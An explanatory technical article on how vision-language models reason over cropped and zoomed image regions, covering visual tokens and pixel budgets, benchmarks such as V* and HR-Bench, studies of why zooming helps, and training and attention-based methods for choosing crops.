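# Thinking with images: how vision models reason over cropped regions, and what happens when the crop misses the evidence

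## How a vision model sees an image, and what a crop changes

Thinking with images means that an AI model works on a picture while it reasons about a question. Most often the model picks out one part, has it enlarged and looks again before it answers. Models that do this are vision-language models, such as GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen, which take an image and a question in ordinary language and write a reply. Direct answering is simpler: the model takes in the whole image once and does everything after that in text.

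Looking again at a crop of the original image can help because the model's first view is often coarse. An ordinary phone takes photos of twelve million pixels or more, and many models shrink them heavily before processing them. A distant street sign that a person could read by zooming in may be too small to read in the model's input, and the model may then guess what it says.

### Visual tokens and the pixel budget

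A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens. An image must also become tokens, so a part of the network called the vision encoder divides the image into a grid and turns each square into a list of numbers called a visual token.

*ResVision* (AllSpark Team, 2026) traces how Alibaba's Qwen3.8 converts an image into tokens. The encoder cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and converts each patch into numbers. Further layers pass information between the patches. A small network then merges every block of two by two patches into one token, which therefore represents 32 by 32 pixels. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same merging step in an earlier version. Some other models start with patches of 14 by 14 pixels, so each token represents 28 by 28 pixels. One of these, Kimi-VL, converts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 1,024 tokens, according to *VTCBench*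 (2025), a benchmark of long texts turned into images.

Every visual token uses memory and computing time, so developers cap the number of tokens per image. This cap is called the pixel budget, and software shrinks larger images to fit it. The first pass is the model's processing of the whole shrunken image.

A model with a budget of 1,024 tokens, each covering 28 by 28 pixels, can take in about 0.8 megapixels. A photograph of 4000 by 3000 pixels has about fifteen times that many, so each side must be scaled by √(802,816 / 12,000,000), or about 0.26, which leaves an image of roughly 1,035 by 776. Each token now covers a square about 108 pixels wide in the original. A sign 100 pixels square in the original shrinks to about 26 pixels square, or about 85% of one token's area. The model encodes the sign's lettering, its border and a strip of the wall behind it together in one list of numbers,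 or in several if a grid line crosses the sign.

Suppose we now crop a 400 by 400 pixel square around the sign from the original file and render it at 448 by 448. The crop becomes a grid of 16 by 16 tokens, or 256 in total. The sign is now 112 pixels wide and covers 16 tokens, four in each direction. The crop adds a quarter to the number of tokens used in the first pass, and the sign covers nearly nineteen times as many tokens as it did then.

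Budgets vary between products. OpenAI counts in squares of 32 pixels. By default, its GPT-6 Astra keeps an image at full size if it needs no more than 30,000 squares, while the "high" setting has a lower limit of 2,500. Anthropic's Claude models use squares of 28 pixels, with a limit of 1,568 tokens in the standard tier and 4,784 in the high-resolution tier. Both tiers also limit the length of the longer side. Under these rules, the sign in the same photograph has the following sizes.

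| How the picture reaches the model | Tokens used | Width of the sign in tokens | Tokens the sign fills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, 0.8 megapixels | about 1,024 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Claude, standard tier | 1,564 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high" | 2,494 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Claude, high-resolution tier | 4,740 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 11,750 | 3.1 | 9.8 |
| 400-pixel crop rendered at 448 pixels | 256, on top of the first pass | 4.0 | 16 |

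A larger token budget helps, but processing the image at full size takes more than eleven times the tokens of the small first pass, and the sign still gets fewer tokens than it did in the crop. A number plate 30 pixels wide would fill less than one token even at full size. OpenAI advises developers to enlarge small text.

### What a crop adds, and what it takes away

A crop can restore pixels that the first pass discarded, but that is often only part of why it helps. A model that has received every pixel can still fail if the image is given too few tokens.

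*ResVision* includes a photograph of a shoe with four white stripes. At native size, the stripes span two tokens and the model counts three. Enlarging the photograph fourfold adds no information, but the stripes then span eight tokens and the model counts four. To see what goes wrong, *ResVision* measures how fine a pattern the encoder preserves by testing how well simple decoders can rebuild the original pixels from the encoder's output token. The decoders mostly fail to recover patterns that repeat more often than about once every 42 pixels.

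Blur inside a token is one cause of error. Another is that the language model can fail to extract information the tokens contain. The AllSpark Team showed this by placing between 6 and 20 clear shapes in a strip ten tokens long. A simple classifier working directly on the tokens recovered the count every time. The language model was right in at least 93% of cases when there were fewer shapes than tokens, in 27% when the numbers were equal, and never when there were more shapes than tokens.

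*What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a larger scale, using 2,753 failures by three small open models that an oracle crop had corrected. An oracle crop shows the correct region as marked by human annotators, so the model can't be looking in the wrong place. For failures where the model had first seen a shrunken image, the study also tried simpler repairs. One was to cut the region out of the shrunken image and enlarge it, which spreads the same pixels over more tokens. This fixed 47% to 73% of the failures, even when the shrunken image had one-seventeenth as many pixels as the original. Enlarging a random region of equal size from elsewhere in the shrunken image fixed 1% to 3%. New pixels from the original were necessary in 23% to 50% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

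Repairing the worked example without the original file would mean enlarging the sign's 26-pixel-wide patch. That might well be enough to tell whether the sign is blue or green, but a two-digit number 26 pixels wide would be harder to read, and the original file may matter there. The study covers only failures that a perfectly placed crop could repair. It excludes questions whose answers the zoom turned from right to wrong, of which there were between 3 and 53 for each combination of model, benchmark and budget.

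Cropping also leaves out part of the image. *The Perceptual Bandwidth Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) defines the density of a view as the number of tokens available divided by the area they have to cover. In the worked example, the first pass has about 85 tokens per megapixel of the original, and the crop has 1,600. The crop gets that density by leaving out almost 99% of the picture. The paper uses small text as an example. A wide view is enough to find the text but too coarse to read it, while a random zoom would be sharp enough to read it but would probably miss it. Coverage, meaning whether a crop contains the evidence needed to answer the question, is therefore important too.

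Cropping can also discard a region's location in the scene, because the encoder numbers the crop's tokens from the crop's own top left corner. *ResVision* reports a test on 50 images in which software tried to match a patch in the crop to the same patch in the full image. It succeeded every time when the crop was the whole picture, and 28% of the time when the crop's side was an eighth of the original. A model may therefore read "14" correctly in a crop but attach it to the wrong door. One remedy is to give the model the full image along with the crop, as Ge and colleagues did in their oracle condition.

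### The crop loop

Thinking with images divides the work among three roles. The planner chooses the region to examine. It can be the answering model itself, a second model, a map of the model's attention, or a search procedure. An ordinary image-editing program then cuts out the region and enlarges it. The reader is the vision model that interprets the crop. One model can be both planner and reader, in which case it outputs a request for a region, pauses, and continues once it receives the crop.

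The planner specifies its region with a bounding box, four coordinates that set the left, top, right and bottom edges of a rectangle. The following example is invented and uses the same budget as before.

1. A user supplies a 4000 by 3000 photograph of a railway station and asks which platform number appears on the small blue sign by the stairs.
2. Software shrinks the photograph to the pixel budget, and the model makes its first pass. The stairs are plain enough. Beside them is a blue smudge.
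3. The planner requests the box with left edge 2700, top 600, right 3100 and bottom 1000.
4. The program cuts that square from the original file, enlarges it to 448 by 448 pixels and returns it. Its 256 tokens join the question and the first-pass image in the model's context.
5. The reader finds a white "1" on blue, close to the right edge of the crop, with a sliver of something beside it.
6. The planner infers that the box has cut through the sign and requests another, 200 pixels further to the right.
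7. The new crop contains the whole sign. The number is 14, and the model answers.

A trajectory is the full record of such an attempt, including its reasoning, boxes, returned images and final answer. This one used about 1,536 visual tokens, whereas the full-size photograph would have needed about 15,300.

The example could have gone wrong at step 5, where a hastier reader would have stopped and answered "1". Step 3 is also difficult because the planner has seen only the shrunken image. One token there covers 108 pixels of the original, so an error of one token moves the box by more than a quarter of its width. The planner's coordinates may also refer to the shrunken image, in which case the program must multiply them by about 3.9 before cropping. If it doesn't, the crop will be sharp but show the wrong part of the image. OpenAI and Anthropic both warn developers about this conversion.

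### Where the idea came from

Researchers in robotics and computer vision have argued since the 1980s that a seeing system should control where it looks, an approach they call active vision. Liu and colleagues present cropping as a modern case of it, in which the model uses a fixed number of tokens on the most informative parts of the image.

Guided visual search was an early landmark for vision-language models. In *V*, Wu and Xie (2023) built a system whose answering model first judged whether its view of the image was sufficient. If it was not, the model listed the objects it needed, and a second model searched for them one by one, guided by common sense about where such objects tend to be. The crops and their coordinates then went into a working memory, which the answering model used to reply. The answering model's encoder took in images of only 224 by 224 pixels, so search could help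 a great deal. On the test Wu and Xie devised, the same model scored 45% without search and 75% with it.

The approach got its name later, from OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025). Published on 16 April 2025, it announced that the models o3 and o4-mini could crop, zoom and rotate a picture during their chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. They did this without separate specialised models, and o3's score on Wu and Xie's test was close to the maximum. OpenAI has since withdrawn both models from ChatGPT, but the weaknesses it listed are still relevant: redundant crops, basic mistakes of perception even when the crops were useful, and different results from one attempt to the next.

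*Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* (Su, Xia and colleagues, 2025) adopts the phrase "thinking with images" and contrasts it with "thinking about images", in which a model encodes the picture once and then reasons in words. The survey uses the term broadly, to include models that write their own image-processing code and models that generate new pictures as reasoning steps, for example by drawing an auxiliary line on a geometry figure. Cropping with a ready-made tool is the simplest form and the most directly relevant to small details. *Explain Before You Answer* (Ke, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) traces a longer history, from language models that planned in text and called outside vision tools to single models that look for informative regions themselves.

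### The benchmarks

Six sets of test questions supply most of the scores in this field.

- V* is the test from Wu and Xie's paper: 191 questions on photographs that average 2246 by 1582 pixels. Of these, 115 concern an attribute of a small object, such as its colour, and 76 the relative position of two objects. People get 98.95% right.
- HR-Bench has questions about fine detail in still larger pictures, in one version at about 4K resolution and in another at about 8K.
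- VisualProbe consists of search problems with small targets among many distracting objects, graded easy, medium and hard.
- MME-RealWorld-Lite is the reduced version of a large collection of high-resolution practical images, among them street scenes, documents, satellite pictures and surveillance footage.
- ZoomBench contains 845 multiple-choice and counting questions, and its makers marked the key region for each, so that researchers can test oracle crops.
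- O3-Bench uses dense charts and maps, where the answer depends on combining details from separate regions.

V* has so few questions that each one changes a system's score by half a percentage point, so gaps of a point or two between systems mean little.

### Perception in the strongest models

Better models and bigger budgets have not removed the weakness. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that Google published in November, contains 544 questions that are easy for people, in groups of four close variants. It tested 18 models on each question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their average chance of answering all four variants correctly four times in a row was 85.8%.

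Kelly and colleagues had a language model sort the wrong answers by cause. It attributed 73% of them to visual perception, and a second model from a different company attributed 72%. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting (23%). Some of this reflects the mix of questions, since 58% of them come with an image, but the gap remains when the subjects are scored separately. On the strict sixteen-out-of-sixteen measure, the nine best models scored between 83% and 98% on mathematical and algorithmic questions and between 62% and 90% on vision. People did best on the visual questions, though they attempted a larger pool of candidate questions.

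Longer reasoning helped little on vision questions. When Kelly and colleagues turned down the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its strict score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision questions. Su and colleagues had already offered a reason to expect this: a model that encodes the image once works from the same tokens however long it reasons, whereas a crop gives it new ones.

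It is unknown whether cropping would have corrected these answers, because the models had no tools and received each image uncropped. The error rates are also a poor guide to everyday use, since Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some earlier model had failed. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 questions chosen because people find them easy, also reports consistent weaknesses in perception, so the finding does not depend on one set of images. Small size is probably not the only cause of the errors, though. Judging a direction or following a path often requires seeing the wider scene, which a tight crop removes. In 16% of the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined, the mistake involved an object partly hidden or overlapped by something else, such as one key in a bunch on a ring, and enlarging the image does not reveal the hidden part.

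## Deciding whether to crop

Every crop uses tokens and time, and occasionally one turns a right answer into a wrong one. Whether a crop is worthwhile depends on whether it would give the model new pixels or only a better view of pixels it already has.

### Four explanations for why zooming works

The simplest explanation is that shrinking the image for the first pass removed the detail, so only a crop from the original file can recover it.

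A competing explanation is that the detail survives downsizing but covers too few tokens for the model to read, so enlarging the same pixels should be enough. Dragonfly, a 2024 system, provides support for this. When trained on crops from a small 336-pixel version of each image, it kept most of the gain from training on crops of the original.

Other researchers think cropping helps because it removes clutter that competes with the target. HiDe, a 2026 method, raised accuracy by masking the background without changing the resolution, while enlarging the whole image did not help.

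According to the last account, the language model fails to use information already in the first pass's tokens, and giving it the right tokens again would work as well as a crop.

Each account rests on gains in benchmark averages, which can't show why a model got a particular question wrong. Ge and colleagues therefore compared the accounts on individual failures. They tested three small open models (Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B) on V*, ZoomBench and 1,000 TextVQA questions about photographs that contain text. For each question, they kept the first pass fixed and changed only the second look.

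The study included a failure if the model first answered incorrectly, then gave the right answer a probability above one half when shown the correct crop, but not when shown a random crop of the same size. The researchers then tried four kinds of second look on each failure and assigned it to the least resource-intensive one that worked, provided that the same operation on a random region did not also work.

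| Second look | Image tokens in the model's context | Failures assigned, objects | Failures assigned, text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse: hand the region's existing tokens back, with no new encoding | 4 to 251 | 19% | 9% |
| Isolation: mask the surroundings, or re-encode the region at its first-pass size | 247 to 251 | 22% | 12% |
| Enlargement: spread the pixels already received over more tokens | 503 | 33% | 41% |
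| New pixels: cut the region from the original file | 503 | 26% | 39% |

The token counts are medians for Qwen2.5-VL on V* after a first pass of 247 tokens. The shares cover failures in which the first pass had at most half of the original image's pixels. There were 1,193 such failures on V* and ZoomBench combined, and 1,009 on TextVQA.

The random-region control matters most for the clutter account. Masking everything outside the correct region fixed 23% to 38% of the object failures, depending on the model, but doing the same with a random region fixed 9% to 15%. A good part of the apparent benefit of removing clutter therefore came from chance or from changing the input at all. Enlargement does not have this problem, since it fixed 65% to 74% of the same failures on the correct region and only 1% or 2% on a random one. These rates are higher than the 33% in the table because the table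 counts only the failures that enlargement fixed after reuse and isolation had both failed.

Which account applies depends largely on how much the first pass shrank the image. When it kept a seventeenth of the original pixels, enlargement fixed 47% to 73% of failures, and the share of failures that needed new pixels was 23% on V*, 41% on ZoomBench and 50% on TextVQA. When it kept a quarter of the pixels, those shares fell to 12%, 23% and 23%. Each halving of the pixel count multiplied the odds of needing new pixels by about 1.5.

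The same trend holds when the questions stay the same. Ge and colleagues looked at 304 cases from V* and ZoomBench in which a crop corrected the model's answer at both levels of shrinkage. The crop's new pixels were necessary in 45% of these cases at the coarser level and 16% at the finer one.

The studies disagree mostly because they tested at different image resolutions. When the image is near full size, isolation and reuse explain most of the errors that cropping fixes, as HiDe's result would suggest. When the image is moderately shrunk, enlargement explains the largest share, as with Dragonfly. The lost-detail explanation works best when the image is heavily shrunk or the target is text.

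### How much to enlarge

Ge and colleagues also varied how much they enlarged the region relative to its size on the first pass. On objects, enlarging the pixels the model had already received brought performance close to its ceiling only at 6 to 12 times the original width and height, or 36 to 144 times as many tokens. The total is still small because the targets are tiny. A region of two by two tokens enlarged eightfold in each dimension needs 256 tokens.

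Enlarging crops of the original image beyond their native size also helped. When an image has been shrunk seventeen-fold in area, enlarging a region fourfold per side restores it to about its native size. Enlarging it eightfold per side adds no information, but it fixed a further 8% to 27% of the object failures.

For text, enlarging the pixels the model had already received fixed at most around half of the failures. Fourfold enlargement was enough to reach that maximum, and very large renderings did worse. Crops from the original file fixed about 90% at threefold enlargement. Even with the best enlargement for each question, 27% to 35% of the text failures needed new pixels, compared with 6% to 17% on V*.

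Based on this, Ge and colleagues propose enlarging the crop first and fetching the original pixels only if the model then puts less than 90% probability on its own answer. On the object failures at seventeen-fold shrinkage, this policy fetched new pixels for 36% to 68% of cases and kept 81% to 98% of the repairs. For most users, though, the policy is inefficient because an enlarged crop and an original crop take the same number of tokens, so trying the enlarged crop first means 36% to 68% more encoding than going straight to the original. The policy makes sense when the original pixels are hard to get, for instance when the full photograph is still on a phone with a slow connection, but not when the file is already in memory.

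### A larger first pass instead

The obvious alternative to cropping is to raise the limit on image pixels, so that the planner doesn't have to find anything. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *InSight-o3*. They gave Gemini-2.5-Flash, a Google model from 2025, images of at most 1280 by 1280 pixels or at most 3500 by 3500, with and without a second model that finds regions on request.

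| Benchmark | Low resolution | Low, with region finder | High resolution | High, with region finder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* | 72.8 | 85.5 | 80.1 | 88.3 |
| HR-Bench (4K) | 75.0 | 82.7 | 83.5 | 83.0 |
| TreeBench (small objects in busy scenes) | 48.9 | 52.6 | 49.9 | 53.6 |
| VisualProbe, hard | 17.9 | 26.4 | 39.6 | 38.3 |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite | 55.6 | 56.1 | 56.5 | 56.4 |
| O3-Bench | 49.8 | 61.1 | 60.4 | 68.3 |
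| Average | 53.3 | 60.7 | 61.7 | 64.7 |

On average, the region finder and the extra resolution help about equally, and using both helps more than either alone, but the results vary by benchmark. On V*, which has one or two targets per question, cropping from a coarse view beat the larger view by five points. On the hard part of VisualProbe, where many distractors can keep the finder from picking out the target, the larger view won by thirteen. Once the resolution was high, the finder added nothing on HR-Bench, the hard VisualProbe questions and MME-RealWorld-Lite, but it still added about eight points on V* and O3-Bench.

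The high setting allows 7.5 times as many pixels as the low one. At one token per 28-pixel square, the limits would be about 2,090 and 15,600 tokens, although an average V* photograph would need only about 4,500 at full size. The low-resolution system saves less computation than it appears to, because the region finder must also process the image. When Li and colleagues cut the finder's input from 3.2 to 0.8 megapixels, with GPT-5-mini as the answering model, accuracy fell from 89.4% to 85.3% on V* and from 62.3% to 56.0% on O3-Bench. The number of requests per question rose slightly, from 2.69 to 2.82.

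A crop also helps less as the first pass improves, even if the crop is always in the right place. Ge and colleagues found that a correct crop raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on V* by 37 points when the image was shrunk eighteenfold, 25 when it was shrunk fourfold and 11 at native size. On TextVQA the gains were 25, 9 and zero. Cropping seems not to help with text the model already sees at full size, but it still helps with small objects.

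Cropping usually takes fewer tokens than processing the full-size image. The station photograph's first pass and two crops took about a tenth of the tokens that the full-size image needs. But a service that keeps nothing between turns has to process the whole context again each time the model asks for a crop. On such a service, the first pass and seven successive crops use about as many tokens as the full-size photograph.

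The margin between cropping and using a higher resolution can be much narrower. On Claude's standard tier, the photograph takes 1,564 tokens. If the earlier context isn't stored, the model has to process it again with each 256-token crop, so one crop brings the total to 3,384 tokens and a second brings it to 5,460, more than the 4,740 of the high-resolution tier. If the context is stored, only the new crop needs processing, and the total stays below the high-resolution tier's even after a dozen crops.

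### Training a model to ask only when it helps

A developer can also let the model decide whether to crop, but the model must be trained to decide well. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each question several times and training reinforces the attempts that earn the most reward. If the reward counts only accuracy, the model tends to stop zooming. *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* (2026) attributes this to poor zooming early in training. Attempts that use the zoom tool score lower than attempts that don't, so training discourages zooming before the model has learned to do it well. Developers responded by adding a bonus for using the tool, which led models to zoom on everything.

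Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools Always Beneficial?*, tried to get between the two. Their model, AutoTool, is a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that begins each answer with a marker declaring whether it will use the zoom tool. The reward then depends on the declared mode:

- With the tool on, a valid zoom and a correct answer earn a bonus of 1, and a zoom followed by a wrong answer costs half a point.
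- With the tool off, a correct answer without zooming earns the same bonus of 1.

A balancing term raises the bonus for whichever mode the model has been using less, until it has used both about equally. For the last 20 of 80 training rounds, the researchers remove that term and let the model choose freely. Without the term from the start, the model drifted towards never zooming and scored 84.3% on V*, compared with 90.1% for the full method. Setting the penalty for a failed zoom to zero lowered the score by only 0.6 points, about one question.

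Most of AutoTool's 21-point gain on V* came from training on this sort of question. The untrained model scored 69.1% and AutoTool 90.1%, while the same kind of training with no zooming reached 85.3%. DeepEyes, an earlier model that zooms on every question, reached 87.4%, so choosing when to zoom added 2.7 points over always zooming, or five questions out of 191.

The gap is clearer on POPE, a set of questions about whether an object is present in a fairly small picture. DeepEyes scored 86.0%, slightly below the untrained model's 87.2%, while AutoTool scored 88.9% and switched the tool off much more often than on V*. AutoTool also finished one part of POPE in 7.2 minutes, compared with 13.1 for DeepEyes, and cut running time on HR-Bench by 34% to 38%. Ma and colleagues give an example of an error that cropping less often can avoid. When asked about a person's position relative to a car, DeepEyes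 zoomed in on the car alone and then answered wrongly.

AutoTool rewards a zoom whenever the final answer is correct, even if the model could have answered without it. *AdaTooler-V* (2025) instead gives each training question a benefit score, which measures whether the tool improves the answer, and rewards or penalises tool use based on that score.

Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a VLM Look?*, apply the test to each request for a crop instead of each question. Just before the model receives a crop, they measure the probability it assigns to the correct answer if it has to reply immediately. They compare this with the probability after the requested crop and after a random patch of the same size. A request earns credit only if the requested crop gives a higher probability than both alternatives. Any other request incurs a penalty of 0.05, and a limit of six requests guarantees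 that a wrong answer never outscores a right one.

Before this training, only 10% to 12% of requests passed both comparisons. Afterwards, the model scored 6.3 to 9.4 points higher on V* and HR-Bench than a model trained from the same starting point on final answers alone. It made almost as many requests, 1.78 per question against 1.84, so the gain came almost entirely from better requests rather than fewer. About a third of its requests still failed the test.

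### A coarse first pass, with detail on request

The methods above mostly aim at accuracy. Others aim to reduce computation by starting with a smaller image and letting the model request detail afterwards. In *Look Where It Matters*, Shabtay, Kimhi and colleagues (2026) present AwaRes, a system that first gives the model the image at half its width and height, which takes a quarter of the tokens. The model then either answers or requests one or more sharp crops from a fixed menu of ten: the four quarters of the image, four halves, the centre and the whole.

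To build training examples, the researchers had one model answer each question at both resolutions and a second model judge the answers. If the coarse image was enough, the example taught the model to answer directly. If it wasn't, a third model located the evidence, and the example taught the model to crop that region.

Training on those examples alone made the model call the tool too often. According to the labels, the coarse image was enough in 81% of cases, but the model answered directly in only 46%. Reinforcement learning raised this to 72%, with penalties of 2 points for not calling the tool when detail was necessary and about a quarter of a point for calling it. Without prior training on the examples, reinforcement learning produced a model that barely used the tool, the same collapse that appeared with accuracy rewards.

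Across six benchmarks, AwaRes averaged 80.3% while using 36% of the full-resolution tokens. The unmodified model averaged 80.5% at full resolution and 73.4% at the coarse resolution. VisionThink, which can only reload the whole image at full resolution, scored 79.2% and used 61% of the tokens. On charts, VisionThink used 115% because it so often processed both the coarse image and the full one.

AwaRes saves tokens but doesn't improve accuracy on V*, where it scored 71.2%, the same as the original model at full resolution. Three models that zoom freely scored between 80% and 85%. Its coarse menu of crops probably explains the gap. The smallest crop is a quarter of the image at its native size, so AwaRes restores detail but never enlarges a small object beyond native size, which is what helped in the experiments of Ge and colleagues.

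The averages for DeepEyes, one of those rivals, are also suspect. Shabtay and colleagues report 34.4% for it on POPE, while Ma and colleagues measured 86.0%, so something in Shabtay and colleagues' set-up probably did not suit the model.

Token count only partly determines how long a system takes. AwaRes took 0.61 seconds per question on average, and the other adaptive systems took 2 to 12 times as long. Giving DeepEyes the coarse image cut its tokens by nearly three quarters but made it only 1.2 times faster, because it spends most of its time writing out its reasoning. On faster serving software, AwaRes processed 64% fewer visual tokens than the full-resolution model but took only 31% less time.

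### Training the crop away

If many repairs need no new pixels, a model might learn to do without the crop. In *Zooming without Zooming*, Wei, He and colleagues (2026) used crops only to make training data. Large models generated questions and consensus answers from close-ups of small regions. A smaller model then learned to answer the same questions from the whole image, with a box drawn around the region to show which object the question meant. At test time, the smaller model answers from the whole image without a box or a crop.

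After training on 74,000 such examples, Qwen3-VL-8B's average over four benchmarks rose from 76.5% to 81.9%. Without this training, the model scored 79.1% with its official zoom tool. The trained model also ran about ten times as fast as the zooming systems.

Wei and colleagues then removed the zoom tool from two models that had learned to use it. DeepEyes's average score fell from 74.4% to 72.4%, and that of Thyme, a similar model, fell from 74.0% to 73.4%. The models evidently kept much of what they had gained from learning to zoom, and the tool itself contributed little.

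*Thinking Without Images* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) teaches a model to write as if it had zoomed in. The model names a region and describes what a closer look would show, using only the original tokens. During training, a frozen copy of the model also has the real crops and the correct answer, and the model learns to move its predictions towards the copy's at every word. The 4B model improved from 70.4% to 76.7% over four benchmarks and ran 1.5 to 2.7 times as fast as models that crop. Most of the gain on V* came from the crops. Accuracy there rose from 80.1% to 88.0% when the copy had both the crops and the answer, but only to 82.2% when it had the answer alone.

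These comparisons somewhat overstate the method's advantage, because the cropping models in them mostly build on the older Qwen2.5-VL. Qwen3-VL-8B with no extra training already scored 72.6% in the comparison by Cai and colleagues, about the same as DeepEyes at 72.8%. When Wei and colleagues trained the older model their way, it averaged 75.9%, and Mini-o3, a cropping model of the same size and base, averaged 76.1%. When size and base model are the same, the two approaches are about equally accurate, and the advantage of training a model to answer without cropping is speed.

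Cai and colleagues' method has two further drawbacks. The student's account of what it "can now see" describes a crop that was never made, so it is weaker evidence of what the model inspected than a real crop would be. The method also needs images with the evidence already marked, 19,000 in this case. When the model proposed its own regions for training, the gains shrank, by more than half on HR-Bench.

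Wei and colleagues argue that training can replace any operation that only rearranges information the model already has, such as enlarging part of an image, but not one that fetches new information, such as loading a web page. In a footnote, they add that if the software shrank the image first, a crop brings back detail that no amount of training can recover. They trained their student model on full-resolution images, so it had that detail. But encoding an 8K image at full resolution takes about 32,000 tokens, each covering 32 by 32 pixels, and a developer who shrinks the image to save money needs crops again.

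Training narrowed the gap between whole-image and cropped accuracy on ZoomBench from 25 points to about 15. Even with every pixel available, the trained 8B model scored 58.1% from the whole image, compared with 73.4% from the marked crop, so a correct crop still helps.

### A rule for deciding

The evidence supports a rule that a developer can apply before any model does the choosing.

1. If the question concerns the layout of the scene, or how large objects stand in relation to each other, answer from the whole image.
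2. Otherwise, divide the original pixel count by the number the model receives. If the result is 1, the software has not shrunk the image.
3. If the evidence is writing and the image has shrunk, crop from the original file and draw the region three to four times as large per side as on the first pass. If the writing is already at full size, don't crop.
4. If the evidence is an object only a token or two across, crop it even from an image at full size, and enlarge it about eightfold per side.
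5. If the evidence lies in several places, or nothing in the first pass suggests where it is, raise the pixel budget before cropping.

Step 5 also has to be affordable, which depends on whether the service stores earlier context. Someone who asks the same kind of question thousands of times should consider training the model to answer without cropping, provided it can take the images at full size.

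The thresholds are rough because they come mainly from open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the only larger system in the resolution comparison dates from 2025. Current models with bigger budgets will shrink fewer images, so a crop will more often enlarge part of the image without adding detail. The best safeguard is to test a few hundred of one's own questions with and without crops, and to count both the answers that cropping corrects and the ones it makes wrong.

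A model's confidence is a weaker guide to whether to crop. In Ge and colleagues' enlarge-first policy, stopping whenever Qwen3-VL was 90% confident lost 19% of the repairs, because some of its confident answers were wrong.

The rule also depends on the crop landing in the right place, as it did in that study. When Ge and colleagues asked the models to mark the region themselves on images shrunk seventeen-fold, the boxes covered the centre of the target for only 19% to 62% of questions. With those boxes, 33% to 78% of the failures that a correct crop would have fixed stayed wrong, whichever kind of second look followed. Shrinking the images less in the first pass helped here too. On V*, the share of questions where Qwen2.5-VL's box covered the target's centre rose from 19% at seventeen-fold shrinkage to 46% at fourfold.

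## Choosing the region and its size

The planner has to choose the crop's location and size before it has a clear view of its target. Developers can train a model to do this, but several methods get a usable region without such training. Some derive it from the model's internal attention. Others query the model about one part of the image after another, or prompt it to output coordinates.

### Guided search

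These methods build on the search algorithm that Wu and Xie published in 2023, or react against it. Their search model takes the name of one object and returns a box with a confidence score, along with a heatmap of places that might repay a closer look. The search then goes like this:

1. If the confidence is high, the search returns the box and ends.
2. If the confidence is low but the heatmap has a clear peak, the program uses the heatmap as it stands.
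3. If the heatmap is faint everywhere, the program asks the model where such an object is most likely to be. For a boat the answer might be the river, and the model then marks the river on a new heatmap.
4. The program cuts the image into four equal parts (two, if the image is long and narrow), ranks them by the heatmap and starts again with the most promising part. It gives up when the parts become too small.

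On the 245 targets in V*, the search took 4.65 steps on average to reach the part containing the target, while the best unguided order took 6.62. These averages leave out targets that a search failed to find. Without the common-sense question in step 3, the search took 5.36 steps on average. Each target took about six seconds on one data-centre GPU.

Common sense is unreliable for finding objects in unexpected places, such as a boat on a trailer. The search can also miss a target split between two parts of the image. It often failed on diagrams because it was trained only on common objects. Wu and Xie had to train the search model specially and add components for drawing boxes and heatmaps. Later researchers looked for signals that an ordinary model already produces.

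### Following the model's attention

When a language model produces a word, it gives an attention weight to every token in its context, including the visual tokens. Placing the visual tokens' weights over the image gives a rough map of what influenced the word.

Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, tested whether this map is useful even when the model answers incorrectly. They took TextVQA questions where the answer's exact location was known, and compared the attention inside the answer's box with the average over other boxes of the same size. In most layers of the four models they tested, attention was clearly stronger in the answer's box. It was about as strong for wrong answers as for right ones, so the models had often attended to the right text but failed to read it.

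ViCrop turns the model's attention map into a crop. Raw attention is a poor guide because some tokens attract it regardless of the question. ViCrop therefore runs the model once with the user's question and once with a request for a general description, then divides the first map by the second to isolate the attention caused by the question.

ViCrop then slides windows of several sizes, from one to two times the model's input resolution, over the map and finds the position where each encloses the most attention. From these, it picks the window whose total attention falls most when shifted slightly. A window that is far too small sits entirely inside the high-attention area, and one that is far too large leaves space all around that area, so shifting either slightly barely changes its total.

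On V*, ViCrop raised the score of LLaVA-1.5, an open model with 336 by 336 pixel input, from 42.4% to 62.3%. Without an extra step for large photographs, the score was 47.6%. In that step, ViCrop cuts the photograph into blocks, computes a map for each block and joins the maps. The step helps because attention can only locate objects that are at least faintly visible in the model's input, and many V* targets vanish when a photograph shrinks to 336 pixels. The whole procedure added about 1.2 seconds per question on a GPU.

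ViCrop picks a single region, so it does little for questions about counting or about how two objects relate. *LookWise* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines the attention map in these cases. When a model is asked whether a bicycle is to the left or right of a motorcycle, its attention may spread over both, settle on one, or drift to something more eye-catching. In a crowd, the map tends to merge neighbouring people into one blob. *LookWise* extracts the object's name from the question, uses the attention of those words alone, and turns the map into several boxes.

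Another difficulty is that a model has dozens of layers, each with its own attention map. *ConFoThinking* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) found that layer 22 of Qwen3-VL-8B was the layer that most often attended most strongly to the correct region, but it did so in only 19.3% of examples. A method that always reads the same layer will therefore often read a blurred map. Querying with a short phrase that named the evidence also gave a sharper map than querying with the full question.

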